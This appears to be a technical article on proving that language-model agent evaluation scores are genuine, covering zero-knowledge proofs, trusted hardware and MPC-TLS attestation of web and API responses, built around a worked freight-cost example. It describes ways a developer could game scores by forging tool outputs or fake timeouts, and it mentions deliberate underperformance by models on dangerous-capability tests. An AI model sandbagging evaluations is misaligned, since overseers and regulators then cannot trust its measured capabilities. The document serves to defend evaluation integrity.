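# Attesting web data and tool responses in verified evaluations of language model agents

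## What has to be proved when an agent's score depends on the outside world?

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers of large language models run many evaluations on their own machines and publish the scores. To check a score, an outsider would need the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that control how it responds), which companies often keep secret. Using cryptography, a developer can prove that a model earned a stated score on a stated test without revealing the weights.

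The method suits tests with fixed questions and answers better than it suits agents, which are language models that act through tools. A surrounding program, the harness, passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. An agent may open web pages, query databases and run code before it answers, so its score depends partly on material that no proof about the model covers.

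### How a committed evaluation works

Before claiming any score in a committed evaluation, the developer publishes a commitment to each of the model, the tasks and the scoring rule. Each commitment is a short value that fixes the content without revealing it. The developer can later open the commitment to reveal that content, but no other.

Most commitments use a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short string (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). Nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. To commit to weights W, the developer draws a random number r and publishes c_W = H(W, r). The random number matters most when the contents are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash all four possible answers to a multiple-choice question and see which one matches the published string.

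A Merkle root is a single hash that commits to many items. The developer hashes every task, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. To show later that a task belonged to a set of 1,000, the developer reveals that task and ten intermediate hashes, and anyone can recompute the path to the root without seeing the other 999 tasks.

The score itself needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) gives the usual form. The prover, who makes the claim, shows the verifier, who checks it, that the prover knows a hidden w for which F(x; w) = y, where the function F and the values x and y are public. A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, and complete if an honest prover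 can always prove a true one. In a committed evaluation, x holds the commitments, w holds the weights and the random numbers, and y is the score. F recomputes the commitments from w, runs the model on every task and applies the scoring rule.

Writing F in the form that a proof system needs used to be specialist work. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, removes most of that work. The developer writes an ordinary program and compiles it for a simple processor. The zkVM then runs the program, records every instruction and memory access, and turns the record into a proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the toy example of a program that takes two secret numbers and publishes their sum. With 2 and 3 as inputs, the prover obtains a proof that the program ran and output 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the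 inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used the same machinery in March 2026 to test a secret quantum circuit. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced two circuits that could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies on far smaller quantum computers than earlier estimates required. Google withheld the circuits to avoid giving attackers a plan. According to the technical paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google simulated the secret circuit inside a zkVM called SP1 on 9,024 test inputs. It derived those inputs from the circuit's own bytes, which made it hard to tailor a circuit to the test. This was a committed evaluation of a circuit rather than a language model, with a hidden artefact, a test, a public scoring program and a proven score.

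Two weeks later Trail of Bits, a security firm, produced a proof for a supposed circuit with none of the resource-intensive operations that Google's circuits needed millions of. The proof passed Google's original checking code, but the firm had no such circuit. It had found that the scoring program didn't check the format of its private input, and had supplied malformed bytes that made the program skip counting those operations. Google patched the program, and its scientific claims stand. The proof system had worked as designed, since the program did run on those bytes and output that score.

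Compiler bugs can cause the same kind of failure, because a zkVM proof covers the compiled program rather than its source code. Of 88 known bugs that Tan and colleagues collected, 48 made a program running in SP1 publish a wrong output, which SP1 would prove as readily as a right one. A commitment to an evaluation's scoring rule should therefore fix the compiled program as well as its source code, and outsiders should test the compiled version.

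A trusted execution environment (TEE) does something similar with hardware. It is an isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement about which code it has loaded, using a key that never leaves the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a committed evaluation this way in *Attestable Audits*. Their TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties hashes of the model, test code and dataset to the result. Anyone relying on that result must trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in their prototype. Their setup had to run a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics hardware to close most of that gap.

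### The first demonstration, on fixed datasets

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of proven evaluations for arbitrary machine learning models. (A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that needs no conversation between prover and verifier.) They start from a private model f with weights W and a public dataset of inputs x_i with correct answers y_i. The provider converts the model into a circuit of arithmetic constraints, runs it on every x_i, and generates one proof per run. Each proof carries the hash H(W), so a verifier can see that the same weights produced all the answers. The provider then publishes

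(Π, H(W), (1/N) Σ |y_i − f(x_i)|),

where the last term is the average error and Π is a proof about proofs: it establishes that every single-run proof is valid and that the provider computed the average correctly. A simpler variant bundles the individual proofs and lets the verifier work out the score, at the cost of exposing every answer the model gave.

The hash also lets customers check whether they are being served the model that was evaluated. South and colleagues worry about what they call a Volkswagen scenario, in which a vendor tunes a model for safety, reports its safety results, and then serves customers the untuned version because it performs better. A customer who doubts an answer can demand a proof that weights with the published hash produce it, and a vendor that cannot supply one fails the challenge.

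In 2024, proving took 0.3 seconds for a digit classifier with 3,600 parameters and 2,781 seconds for a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. The language model's proof covered only one token, so a 100-token answer would have needed more than three days of proving unless many machines shared the work. Checking took under three seconds. Provers have since become much faster. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2, and *Sable* (2026) covers large language models with public weights, though its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge.

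One of South and colleagues' examples, HumanEval, was already difficult for the scheme. In this benchmark, the model writes short programs and the scorer runs them. Proving that the model wrote a given program is simple enough in principle, but they write that it is "much harder" to prove that the program passed its tests while keeping it private, because the proof must then also cover the execution of the generated code. An agent runs such code in the middle of its work and then acts on the result.

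### The agent loop and its unproved inputs

*ReAct* (2022), an influential early paper on language model agents, described an agent as alternating between observations and actions, with each new action depending on everything so far. Let h_t be the context at turn t, that is, all the text the model has received and produced up to then. The model with weights W outputs a_t, which may include reasoning but ends in a tool call or a final answer. The tool returns an observation o_t, and the harness appends both:

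- h_1 = the task instructions
- a_t = M_W(h_t)
- o_t = whatever comes back from carrying out a_t
- h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_t)

After the last turn, the scoring rule takes the trace (the ordered record of all these texts) and any files the agent produced, and returns a score s.

A proof of the model's computation covers the second line. It can also cover the first, the fourth and the scoring rule without much trouble, since the harness and the scorer are ordinary programs. The third line is different because it describes an event that happened somewhere else. A program inside a zkVM has no operating system and cannot open a network connection, so the host machine supplies the bytes, and the developer asserts that they came from a certain web page.

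The developer therefore proves, roughly, that there are weights matching c_W, and texts o_1 to o_T, such that the model outputs each a_t when given h_t, and the resulting trace earns the score s. This statement does not restrict the texts. Suppose a task asks for a figure that is hard to find in a government database. The developer can answer the agent's first search with an invented page that has the figure in its opening line. The model then copies the figure, and the proof is valid even though the score is meaningless. The developer cannot forge the model's outputs this way, but it holds the weights and can try invented pages in private until one leads to the answer it wants. *zkAgent* identifies the threat of a provider fabricating tool observations and notes that earlier proof systems for language models left tool interactions outside the proof.

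The same gap appears wherever a proof concerns data from elsewhere. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a limit without disclosing the amount. A proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check. It establishes that the number inside a commitment is below the limit, but not that this number matches the firm's order records. Gopalakrishna considers this, rather than the cost of proving, the binding limitation of such systems. That seems right for agents in at least one respect, because a faster prover would not prevent someone from inventing a web page.

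The evaluation also needs evidence, for every turn, that o_t is what the named source returned in response to a_t during this run. This is a claim about provenance, meaning where the data came from, and it is weaker than a claim that the data are true. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) objects to proofs of model inference because a model can compute a hallucination correctly. The objection is fair for personal assistants, whose users want true answers. It has less force in an evaluation, where the scoring rule exists to catch wrong answers and a task may deliberately include an unreliable web page. The agent has to receive what the source served, including any errors.

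Some designs build provenance into each turn. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) writes the loop in nearly the form above and attaches to every turn a proof that covers both the agent's computation and the origin of outside replies. *VET Your Agent* (2025) lets each component of an agent carry its own proof. Common practice lags far behind these designs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works related to the recording of agent runs and found little reporting of traces with any protection against tampering, without which the owner of a trace can edit it.

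### Where observations come from

The evidence that can support an observation depends on where it originated.

Web pages, search results and API replies come from remote servers that the developer does not control. Nobody can recompute what these servers sent, and a page may change within the hour or differ between visitors. Any evidence of what was sent must therefore come from the server or from the exchange with it.

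When code runs in a local sandbox (an isolated computer environment set up for the test), its results follow from the starting state, which consists of the files, installed software, program and inputs. Someone with the same starting state can often rerun the program and compare the results, and a proof system can in principle prove that the program ran correctly. But the sandbox is on the developer's machine, so without a rerun or a proof, the developer can fake its output as easily as a web page.

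Some tests use a second language model to simulate part of the agent's environment. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a model plays the customer who talks to the agent. Other tests have a model imitate a tool that would be expensive or dangerous to run for real. The simulator's replies also come from a computation, so the methods for proving the agent's own model apply to it too, though this takes additional computation. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same message can get a helpful reply from the simulated customer on one attempt and an unhelpful one on the next. Unless the test fixes the random numbers in advance, a developer can rerun the simulator until the customer volunteers the missing detail, then truthfully prove that the model produced that reply.

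One tool call can mix these origins. A script in the sandbox may download a file while it runs, and the simulated customer may run on another company's servers, in which case its replies need the same evidence as those of any other remote service.

### Who would cheat, and in which direction

The prover in an evaluation is normally the model's developer, who also runs the harness and pays for the tools. On a capability test, which measures how well a model does useful work, the developer wants a high score. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) links Nvidia's loss of 589 billion dollars in market value on 27 January 2025 to unverified claims that DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's low reported training cost probably frightened investors at least as much as its scores did, so the loss is weak evidence of what a benchmark point is worth. The paper's other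 example shows the incentive more directly. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, that differed from the model it released.

On tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, the developer instead has an incentive to get a low score, because a high one may oblige it to add safeguards, delay a release or answer to a regulator. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance by models as one of the problems auditors face. When the test involves an agent, the developer can also lower the score by sabotaging the agent's tools, without changing the model.

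It is also easier to forge tool responses that lower an agent's score than ones that raise it. A response that helps the agent has to fit the particular task, while a fake "connection timed out" can hurt it on almost any task. Real services fail often enough that a few fake timeouts look normal. A verifier who asks for evidence only when a tool call succeeds would miss them, so in tests for dangerous capabilities, failed calls need evidence too.

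### A running example

For example, a task in a capability test might require an agent to work out the full cost of importing forty products. A supplier lists the prices on a public web page, and a freight company publishes its 2026 shipping charges through an API that only customers with a secret key can use. The agent must combine the two and save the result in a file named costs.csv. Before the test, the developer committed to the task text and to the correct file. The scoring rule gives 1 if the agent's file matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The run takes three tool calls.

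| Turn | Tool call (a_t) | Observation (o_t) | What an outsider could check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the supplier's price list | Text of the page | The page as it stands now, which may have changed |
| 2 | Request the charges from the freight API | A short reply with forty numbers | Nothing, without a key |
| 3 | Run a script in the sandbox | Printed output, and the file costs.csv | The script's result, given the same sandbox and inputs |

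A developer that wants the point can cheat at any turn. At turn 1, it can add the finished table to the bottom of the price list. At turn 2, it can return charges with the prices already added, sparing the agent the step it tends to get wrong. Cheating is most direct at turn 3, because the scorer grades a file from the sandbox. The developer can let the agent's script fail and supply a correct costs.csv itself. The model then contributes nothing to the score, even if there is a valid proof of every token it produced.

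The same three calls could test for a dangerous capability. The page would describe a software flaw, the API would return technical details, and the script would attack a dummy server and save a password if the attack worked. A single false error message at turn 1 might be enough to give the agent a score of zero and make it look safe.

Unlike the public page, the freight API requires a secret key, which the harness has to send with the request. Anyone who holds the key can run up charges on the developer's account. A verifier therefore needs to confirm that the request went to the freight company and that these forty numbers came back, without learning the key.

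## How can anyone else check what a website told the agent?

Nearly every web page and API reply reaches an agent over HTTPS, which protects it in transit with strong cryptography. But a developer's saved copy of the encrypted exchange with the freight company doesn't prove to an outsider what the company sent, because the developer could have forged the company's reply.

### Why a saved HTTPS session proves nothing

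HTTPS is ordinary web traffic sent through the TLS (Transport Layer Security) protocol. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client (here, the harness) and the server agree on a cipher and derive secret keys for that session. They then exchange data in encrypted records of up to 16 kilobytes each.

During the handshake, the server shows a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. The server also signs its part of the key exchange with the matching private key, so the client knows which domain it has reached. The server protects the page or API reply that follows with a message authentication code (MAC), not a signature. A MAC is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key.

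The client holds the same secret key, because it has to recompute the tag to check that nobody altered the record in transit. Only the client and the server know the key, so if the client didn't write a record, it knows the server did. Nobody else can rule out that the client wrote it. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of TLSNotary, an open-source project that builds tools for authenticating web data, point out that a client with the key can "trivially generate fake transcripts locally". A dishonest developer could open a real connection to the freight company, keep the real certificate and signature, and attach an invented reply with valid tags.

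A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help by itself. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, show this with a strawman protocol that looks sound at first. The client records the encrypted request and reply, which together form M̂ = (Q̂, R̂). It then proves that it knows an encryption key k_Enc and a plaintext reply R for which three things hold:

- each encrypted record R̂_i decrypts under k_Enc to a plaintext R_i followed by a tag σ_i
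- each σ_i is the correct tag for R_i under the MAC key k_MAC
- the claim about the reply is true, for example that a price in it exceeds $1,000

The client also proves that its request had the agreed form and sends the verifier both proofs along with M̂ and k_MAC. With one of the common TLS ciphers, M̂ can decrypt to only one message that passes these checks, so M̂ seems to work as a commitment to what the server sent.

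The strawman is insecure because the client supplied M̂. The client held both keys throughout the session, so it can choose any R, compute the tags, encrypt the result and present it as a recording. All three conditions are then true, and the proof is valid. A proof of model inference that accepts an invented web page has the same flaw. The strawman also takes a lot of computation, since the proof has to decrypt and hash the entire session.

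If the client had to hand over the encrypted reply before it learned the MAC key, it could not have forged the tags. But without that key the client can't run a TLS session, because the server would reject its requests.

### Two parties acting as one client

In DECO, the prover and the verifier jointly act as the client, and each holds only a share of the MAC key. The server runs standard TLS with what appears to be a single ordinary client. This approach is now called MPC-TLS, after multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods that let several parties compute a function of their secret inputs while learning only the output. MPC with two parties is usually called two-party computation.

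The three-party handshake uses arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. One fixed point, G, is public. Anyone who has a secret number s can quickly compute s·G, the sum of s copies of G, but nobody can feasibly work back from s·G to s.

1. The prover opens a connection with an ordinary greeting that includes a random number.
2. The server replies with its certificate, a random number of its own, and a temporary public key Y_S = s_S·G. It signs this key together with both random numbers.
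3. The prover checks the certificate and signature and forwards them to the verifier, who repeats the checks.
4. The verifier picks a secret s_V and sends the prover Y_V = s_V·G.
5. The prover picks a secret s_P and sends the server Y_P = s_P·G + Y_V.

The server treats Y_P as any client's public key and computes the shared secret Z = s_S·Y_P. Substituting for Y_P gives

Z = s_S·(s_P·G + s_V·G) = s_P·Y_S + s_V·Y_S.

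The prover can compute the first term, Z_P = s_P·Y_S, and the verifier can compute the second, Z_V = s_V·Y_S. So Z = Z_P + Z_V, and neither of them knows Z.

TLS derives its session keys from the x-coordinate of Z, and this is where the protocol gets awkward. The prover and verifier hold two points (x_1, y_1) and (x_2, y_2), and the x-coordinate of their sum is

x = λ² − x_1 − x_2, where λ = (y_2 − y_1)/(x_2 − x_1),

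with all arithmetic done modulo a 256-bit prime p. The standard tool for the later steps is a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts a circuit of logic gates and the other evaluates it without seeing the first party's inputs. Its cost depends mostly on the number of AND gates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the formula for x would take over 900,000 of them, even before counting the division.

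They avoid this with a protocol for splitting products. If one party holds a and the other holds b, the protocol gives one of them α and the other β, random-looking numbers where α + β = a·b, and neither learns the other's input. A few rounds of this handle the division and squaring in the formula. The prover then holds z_P and the verifier holds z_V, with z_P + z_V = x modulo p. Adding these inside a garbled circuit takes only about 768 AND gates.

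The rest of the circuit runs TLS's key-derivation function, which repeatedly applies SHA-256. The hand-optimised version has 779,213 AND gates. With the first of DECO's two supported ciphers, the prover receives the whole encryption key and a share k_P of the MAC key, and the verifier receives the other share, k_V. Only the server holds the complete MAC key, k_MAC = k_P + k_V.

The prover could try to cheat by leaving out the verifier's contribution and sending the server s_P·G alone. The prover would then know every key the server uses. But the joint computation still mixes in the verifier's secret, so it would produce a different key from the server's. The server's genuine records would fail the verifier's check, and so would forged ones, because the prover would need the joint key to make valid tags for them.

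### Request, commitment, release

To send the request, the prover needs a valid tag on it, and neither party can compute one alone. Computing the whole tag jointly would be slow for a long request. HMAC, the MAC in DECO's first cipher, computes an inner hash over the key and the message, then an outer hash over the key and the inner result. The prover and verifier jointly compute the state of the inner hash just after it has processed the key, and the prover receives that state. The prover can't recover the key from it but can use it to finish the inner hash over the message alone. Only the short outer hash then needs joint computation, so the amount of joint computation barely depends on the length of the request. The prover then encrypts the request and tag and sends them to the server.

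When the reply arrives, the prover commits to the encrypted request, the encrypted reply and its own key share k_P by sending them to the verifier. The verifier releases k_V only after receiving them. The prover can then check the server's tags and prove things about the reply, but it can no longer change what it sent. To forge the reply, it would have needed to produce valid tags under a key it did not yet know.

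Zhang and colleagues prove this protocol secure against a prover or verifier who departs from it in any way. The proof assumes that nobody can reverse the curve multiplication and that SHA-256's core behaves like a random function. It also assumes an honest server, so it covers only where a reply came from.

After the release, the prover knows the full key and can forge anything that comes later in the same session. The basic protocol therefore allows only one round, in which the client sends all its requests before it receives any reply. An agent needs more rounds because it reads one page before deciding which to open next. The harness can open a new session for every tool call, which adds a handshake each time. Alternatively, it can use an extension of DECO in which the two parties jointly check the tags on each reply and keep the key split until the end.

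That extension needs an extra precaution because a joint procedure for checking tags could also produce them. A prover might submit an invented reply and learn the correct tag for it. Zhang and colleagues require the prover to commit, before the joint computation starts, to the tag it received. If the computed tag differs from the committed one, the verifier stops.

### How the cipher changes the protocol

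DECO supports two ways of protecting TLS records, CBC-HMAC and AES-GCM. CBC-HMAC computes a tag with a MAC key, then encrypts the data and the tag with a different key, so the prover and verifier need to split only the MAC key. AES-GCM uses a single key per direction for both encryption and authentication, so they have to split the encryption key too. The prover then needs the verifier's help to encrypt every 16-byte block of a request, so longer requests take more joint computation.

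GCM computes a tag by evaluating a polynomial at a secret point h, which depends on the key, and masking the result with a fresh value. The polynomial's coefficients are the ciphertext blocks. To avoid evaluating long polynomials jointly, the two parties prepare shares of h, h², h³ and so on at the start of the session, and each evaluates its own part alone. The verifier must never answer twice for the same record number. If it did, the masks would cancel, and the prover could solve for h and forge tags.

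A GCM ciphertext also does not commit the prover to a single plaintext, because someone who knows its key can efficiently find a second key that decrypts it to a different text and still passes the tag check. After the verifier releases its key share, a prover could therefore claim to have held a different share and "open" the recording to text that the server never sent. DECO prevents this by making the prover commit to its key share before it learns the verifier's. Every later proof must then also show that the decryption key matches that commitment.

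TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, dropped CBC-HMAC, so the more efficient variant of DECO works only with TLS 1.2. Version 1.3 also encrypts most of the handshake, including the certificate, which is large enough that decrypting it jointly would take a lot of computation. Because TLS 1.3 uses independent keys for the handshake and for the data, Zhang and colleagues proposed letting the prover learn the handshake keys and read the certificate alone, while the data keys stay split. They outlined this version but did not implement its handshake. Brave's *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3* describes a later protocol, DiStefano, designed for TLS 1.3 from the start.

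### Revealing part of a session

If the prover is willing to reveal the whole session, it can finish by giving the verifier the encryption key, and the verifier decrypts the session and checks the tags. Often the session contains something private, such as a password. The prover can then use selective opening to reveal some parts and hide others, with a proof that the revealed text comes from the committed session.

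The naive method is to prove in zero knowledge that each block of the ciphertext decrypts correctly. The cipher, AES, works on 16-byte blocks, so a full record holds 1,024 blocks of data. Proving that many AES operations was impractical with the proof systems of the time.

With CBC-HMAC, the prover can reveal a whole record without giving away the encryption key. It sends the plaintext openly and proves only that the record's last three blocks, which contain the tag, decrypt to the tag σ. The verifier knows the MAC key by this point, so it can compute the plaintext's tag and compare it with σ. To pass off a different text, the prover would need to find one with the same tag, which would mean breaking the hash function.

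Hiding one part of a record is harder, because the verifier can't recompute a hash over text it doesn't have. A direct proof would have to cover the hashing of the whole record, which takes 256 steps of SHA-256. Zhang and colleagues found a shortcut for secrets that nobody can guess, such as API keys. SHA-256 works through its input in 64-byte blocks and carries a short internal state from each block to the next. The prover reveals the state before and after the hidden block and proves that some block leads from the first state to the second. The proof then covers one step instead of 256, and the verifier computes the rest itself. The shortcut would be unsafe for a bank balance or date of birth, which the verifier could find by guessing.

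GCM is well suited to revealing small pieces of a record. It encrypts each block of text by combining it with an encrypted counter, so the prover can reveal one block by revealing its encrypted counter and proving that counter correct. Including the values needed to check the tag and the prover's key commitment, revealing a single block takes three AES operations and one hash. Revealing a record of 512 blocks this way takes 514 AES operations, because GCM has no equivalent of the three-block trick.

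### Quoting out of context

A genuine fragment can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants to prove that his bank balance is above $1,000 when it isn't. Bob logs in and sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000. In the same session, he opens his list of pending messages, and the bank's server sends the text back to him. He reveals only that fragment, which came from the bank, has valid tags, and looks exactly like a line from an account statement.

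The fragment lacks what Zhang and colleagues call context integrity. Their definition relies on most web data following a grammar. A reply in JSON, the format most APIs use, has a unique parse tree, with the whole reply at the root and names and values further down. The verifier specifies which paths from the root are acceptable, such as the path to the balance inside the object named "checking a/c". A revealed string has context integrity if it is the complete text of a branch at the end of an acceptable path. Bob's string fails this test because it is inside a message, on a different branch.

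Proving this directly would mean parsing the whole reply in zero knowledge. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work with two-stage parsing. The prover first parses the reply R on its own machine, without any proof, and cuts it down to a much shorter string R′. It then proves that R′ relates to R in the agreed way and that the revealed text sits in a permitted position within R′.

The grammar determines how short R′ can be. If a name such as "price" can occur only once in a valid reply, the prover only needs to show that R′ is a piece of R and parses as that name followed by a value. If names are unique only within one object, R′ has to run from the start of the reply so that the verifier can tell which object the value belongs to. Bob's trick fails because JSON puts a backslash before quotation marks inside a message, so the text he typed doesn't parse as a name and a value.

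Missing context matters less in most agent evaluations than in banking. The model normally reads the full reply, so the developer can reveal all of it, and the verifier sees every fragment in context. Context becomes a problem when part of the exchange has to stay hidden, and for agents that part is more often the request than the reply.

### What DECO cost around 2020

The published timings come from a revised version of the 2019 paper. Zhang and colleagues ran the prover and verifier on rented eight-core servers, first in the same region and then in Ohio and Oregon, with a round trip of 67 milliseconds between them. They split the joint computation into preparation, which can be done beforehand because it doesn't depend on the website or the request, and an online part that must run while the server waits.

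| Step | Same region, online | Ohio to Oregon, online | Ohio to Oregon, preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party handshake (TLS 1.2) | 0.37 s | 2.85 s | 10.29 s |
| Tag on one request record, CBC-HMAC | 0.13 s | 2.52 s | 3.19 s |
| Encrypting a 256-byte request, AES-GCM | 0.04 s | 1.21 s | 12.01 s |
| Encrypting a 2-kilobyte request, AES-GCM | 0.20 s | 9.09 s | 18.50 s |

Most of the difference comes from distance, because the two parties exchange many messages and each message has to cross the country. A server may drop a connection that stays silent too long, so taking nine seconds to encrypt a request is risky.

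Proofs about the reply took additional time, which Zhang and colleagues measured in three applications they built. It took 3.67 seconds to prove from a university web page that a student was over 18, 12.68 seconds to prove the price charged on a shopping site, and 12.97 seconds to settle a bet on a share price. The verifier checked each proof in at most 0.05 seconds. The complete share-price application took about 19 seconds across the country, without preparation. Town Crier, an earlier system that relied on trusted hardware, did something similar in 0.6 seconds.

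For an agent that makes fifty web requests, even five seconds of online work per request would add over four minutes to a run. That delay is tolerable in an evaluation, where nobody is waiting for the answer. The application proofs matter less because a developer that reveals the whole reply doesn't need them.

### TLSNotary and the problem of TLS versions

The idea of bringing a second party into a TLS session is older than DECO. According to TLSNotary's history, Dan Smidt proposed it on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. People who traded bitcoins for bank transfers had no neutral way to settle disputes over whether the money had been sent, and a provable copy of the bank's web page would give them one. The first version appeared in June 2014, and a browser extension called PageSigner made it available to ordinary users.

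TLSNotary stopped working when websites moved to TLS 1.2. Earlier versions of TLS derived session keys by feeding one half of the shared secret to the hash function MD5 and the other half to SHA-1, then combining the results, so two parties could easily hold half the secret each. TLS 1.2 replaced both functions with SHA-256, which needs the whole secret at once, and work on TLSNotary paused.

DECO supplied a method for the newer versions of TLS in 2019 and interested Privacy and Scaling Explorations (PSE), a team at the Ethereum Foundation. From 2022, with a PSE grant, TLSNotary's developers rebuilt TLSNotary around MPC-TLS for TLS 1.2. The new design broadly follows DECO's, though the details differ. *Notarization Phase*, an older TLSNotary design document, describes how the two parties moved much of the key derivation out of the garbled circuit by exchanging intermediate hashes. They jointly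 performed only the steps that would otherwise expose a key.

The same document describes a danger to the prover. To let the notary check for cheating, the prover eventually reveals its share of the MAC key for outgoing requests. A notary able to intercept the connection could try to get that share early by making the prover believe that the session had ended. It could then forge a request in the prover's name, such as an order placed through a paid API on the developer's account. The prover therefore has to make sure that the server has closed the connection before revealing its share. TLS has a closing message for this purpose, but many servers ignore it, so TLSNotary's designers had the client send a deliberately invalid message, which requires the server to close the connection.

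TLSNotary's developers first used garbled circuits for proofs about the session, then switched to QuickSilver in version alpha.8. QuickSilver is a zero-knowledge system in which the prover and verifier exchange messages instead of the prover sending one finished proof, so it suits settings where both parties are online anyway. TLSNotary reports that the switch reduced the amount of data sent and made the tool less sensitive to slow networks.

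TLSNotary announced its current release, Beta 1, on 14 November 2026. In the last alpha with published timings for this method, it took 4.0 seconds on a fibre connection and 14.9 seconds on cable, according to TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026).

The project's main weakness is still its support for TLS 1.3. Its FAQ lists only TLS 1.2 as supported and is inconsistent about TLS 1.3, saying in one place that support is "on the roadmap" and in another that there are "no immediate plans" for it. A spring 2026 roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, listed the TLS 1.3 work as paused and planned a 1.0 release for the second half of the year. The FAQ and the roadmap both predate Beta 1, but developers should count on only TLS 1.2 until the project announces otherwise.

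For now this rules out few websites, because client and server pick a TLS version that both support, and TLSNotary describes TLS 1.2 as almost universally deployed. But the current TLS 1.3 standard, *RFC 9846* (2026), formally makes TLS 1.2 obsolete. It was published by the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. TLSNotary will stop working with any server whose operator switches off TLS 1.2. The project has already faced this problem once, and anyone running an evaluation that relies on TLSNotary would need to confirm beforehand that every site in its tasks still accepts TLS 1.2.

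### The freight company's reply, step by step

In the running example, the agent's second tool call asks the freight company for its 2026 charges, and the harness adds the secret key. Suppose the request begins like this:

`GET /charges?year=2026&key=SECRET`

DECO assumes that the verifier supplies a request template in advance, with a blank for the secret. An agent decides what to ask during the run, so the verifier can't know the request beforehand. Instead, the verifier can compare the revealed request with the model's output a_2 afterwards.

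The harness contacts the verifier, and the two carry out the handshake with the freight company's server. The verifier checks that the certificate belongs to the freight company. The harness and verifier encrypt the request jointly, and the harness sends it. TLSNotary's FAQ recommends that the request also ask the server not to compress its reply and to close the connection afterwards. The verifier releases its key share only after the harness has received the encrypted reply and committed to it.

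Next the developer opens the session. It reveals the request except for the characters of the key, much as sinu (2023), in *TLSNotary Updates*, describes users hiding passwords from a verifier. The verifier sees the path, the year and a blank. This is where a context attack could come in. A dishonest developer could send the following request and hide everything after "key=":

`GET /charges?year=2026&key=SECRET&year=2019`

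If the hidden part of the request contained a second, earlier year, the verifier would see a request for the 2026 charges, but many servers would use the second year and return the old ones. The hidden part could also contain an option that makes the freight company's server add up totals for the agent. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem in their share-price application, where the request also contained a private API key. The prover has to show in zero knowledge that the hidden text contains neither "&" nor "=", so it can't add another parameter. Many APIs instead expect the key on a separate header line, and for those the proof should rule out line breaks.

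The verifier also needs to see the path in the request. A company's server may have other pages that repeat whatever a customer has typed into them, such as order notes or saved quotes. A reply from one of those pages would carry the right certificate and valid tags even though the developer wrote its contents.

The reply contains nothing secret, so the developer reveals all of it. TLS uses separate keys for the two directions, so the developer can hand over the key for the server's messages without exposing the request. TLSNotary (2026) offers this as a faster alternative to the zero-knowledge proof for the reply. If the freight company repeats the customer's key in its reply, as some services do, the developer would have to hide that part and could not use the faster method.

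If the company's licence forbids showing its charges to others, the developer can keep the reply hidden as well. TLSNotary's software can prove that a published hash commits to a given part of the session. The evaluation's own proof can then take that hash as a public input and establish that the model received the committed text. The verifier learns that the forty numbers came from the freight company and went to the model, without seeing the numbers. This takes more computation to prove, and the verifier can't notice anything odd in the reply.

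The same method covers some failures. If the freight company's server returns an error saying the key has expired, the message carries the same kind of tags as any other reply, so the developer can prove it is real. A timeout leaves no message to authenticate, so the verifier would have to rely on what it saw of the live session.

TLSNotary requires the prover to upload much more data than the exchange itself contains. For the upgrade it planned for 2025, TLSNotary expected an upload of about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for every kilobyte sent to the server and 40 kilobytes for every kilobyte received. With a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte reply, the freight call would need about 35 megabytes. A reply fifty times longer would add only about 4 megabytes. This suits agents fairly well, since they tend to send short requests and read long pages. The supplier's price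 list is public and doesn't need to be kept secret, and for such data TLSNotary's FAQ recommends a more efficient arrangement in which the verifier relays the traffic.

At the end, the verifier knows that the freight company's server sent these forty numbers in answer to this request. Forwarding the recording wouldn't prove this to anyone else, because the developer now holds the complete keys and could produce a different recording with equally valid tags. Anyone who wasn't part of the session has to trust the verifier about which recording is real.

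## Who has to witness the session, and what does the faster method give up?

Suppose an auditor acts as the verifier when the harness asks the freight company for its 2026 charges. The auditor knows that it followed the protocol, so it can be certain that the forty numbers came from the company. A regulator who reads the record a week later can't be certain, because the record would look the same if the auditor had released its key share early and the developer had forged the reply.

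Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof. It convinces the party that took part in the session, and other people only as far as they trust that party. According to TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (June 2026), every current TLS attestation protocol works this way.

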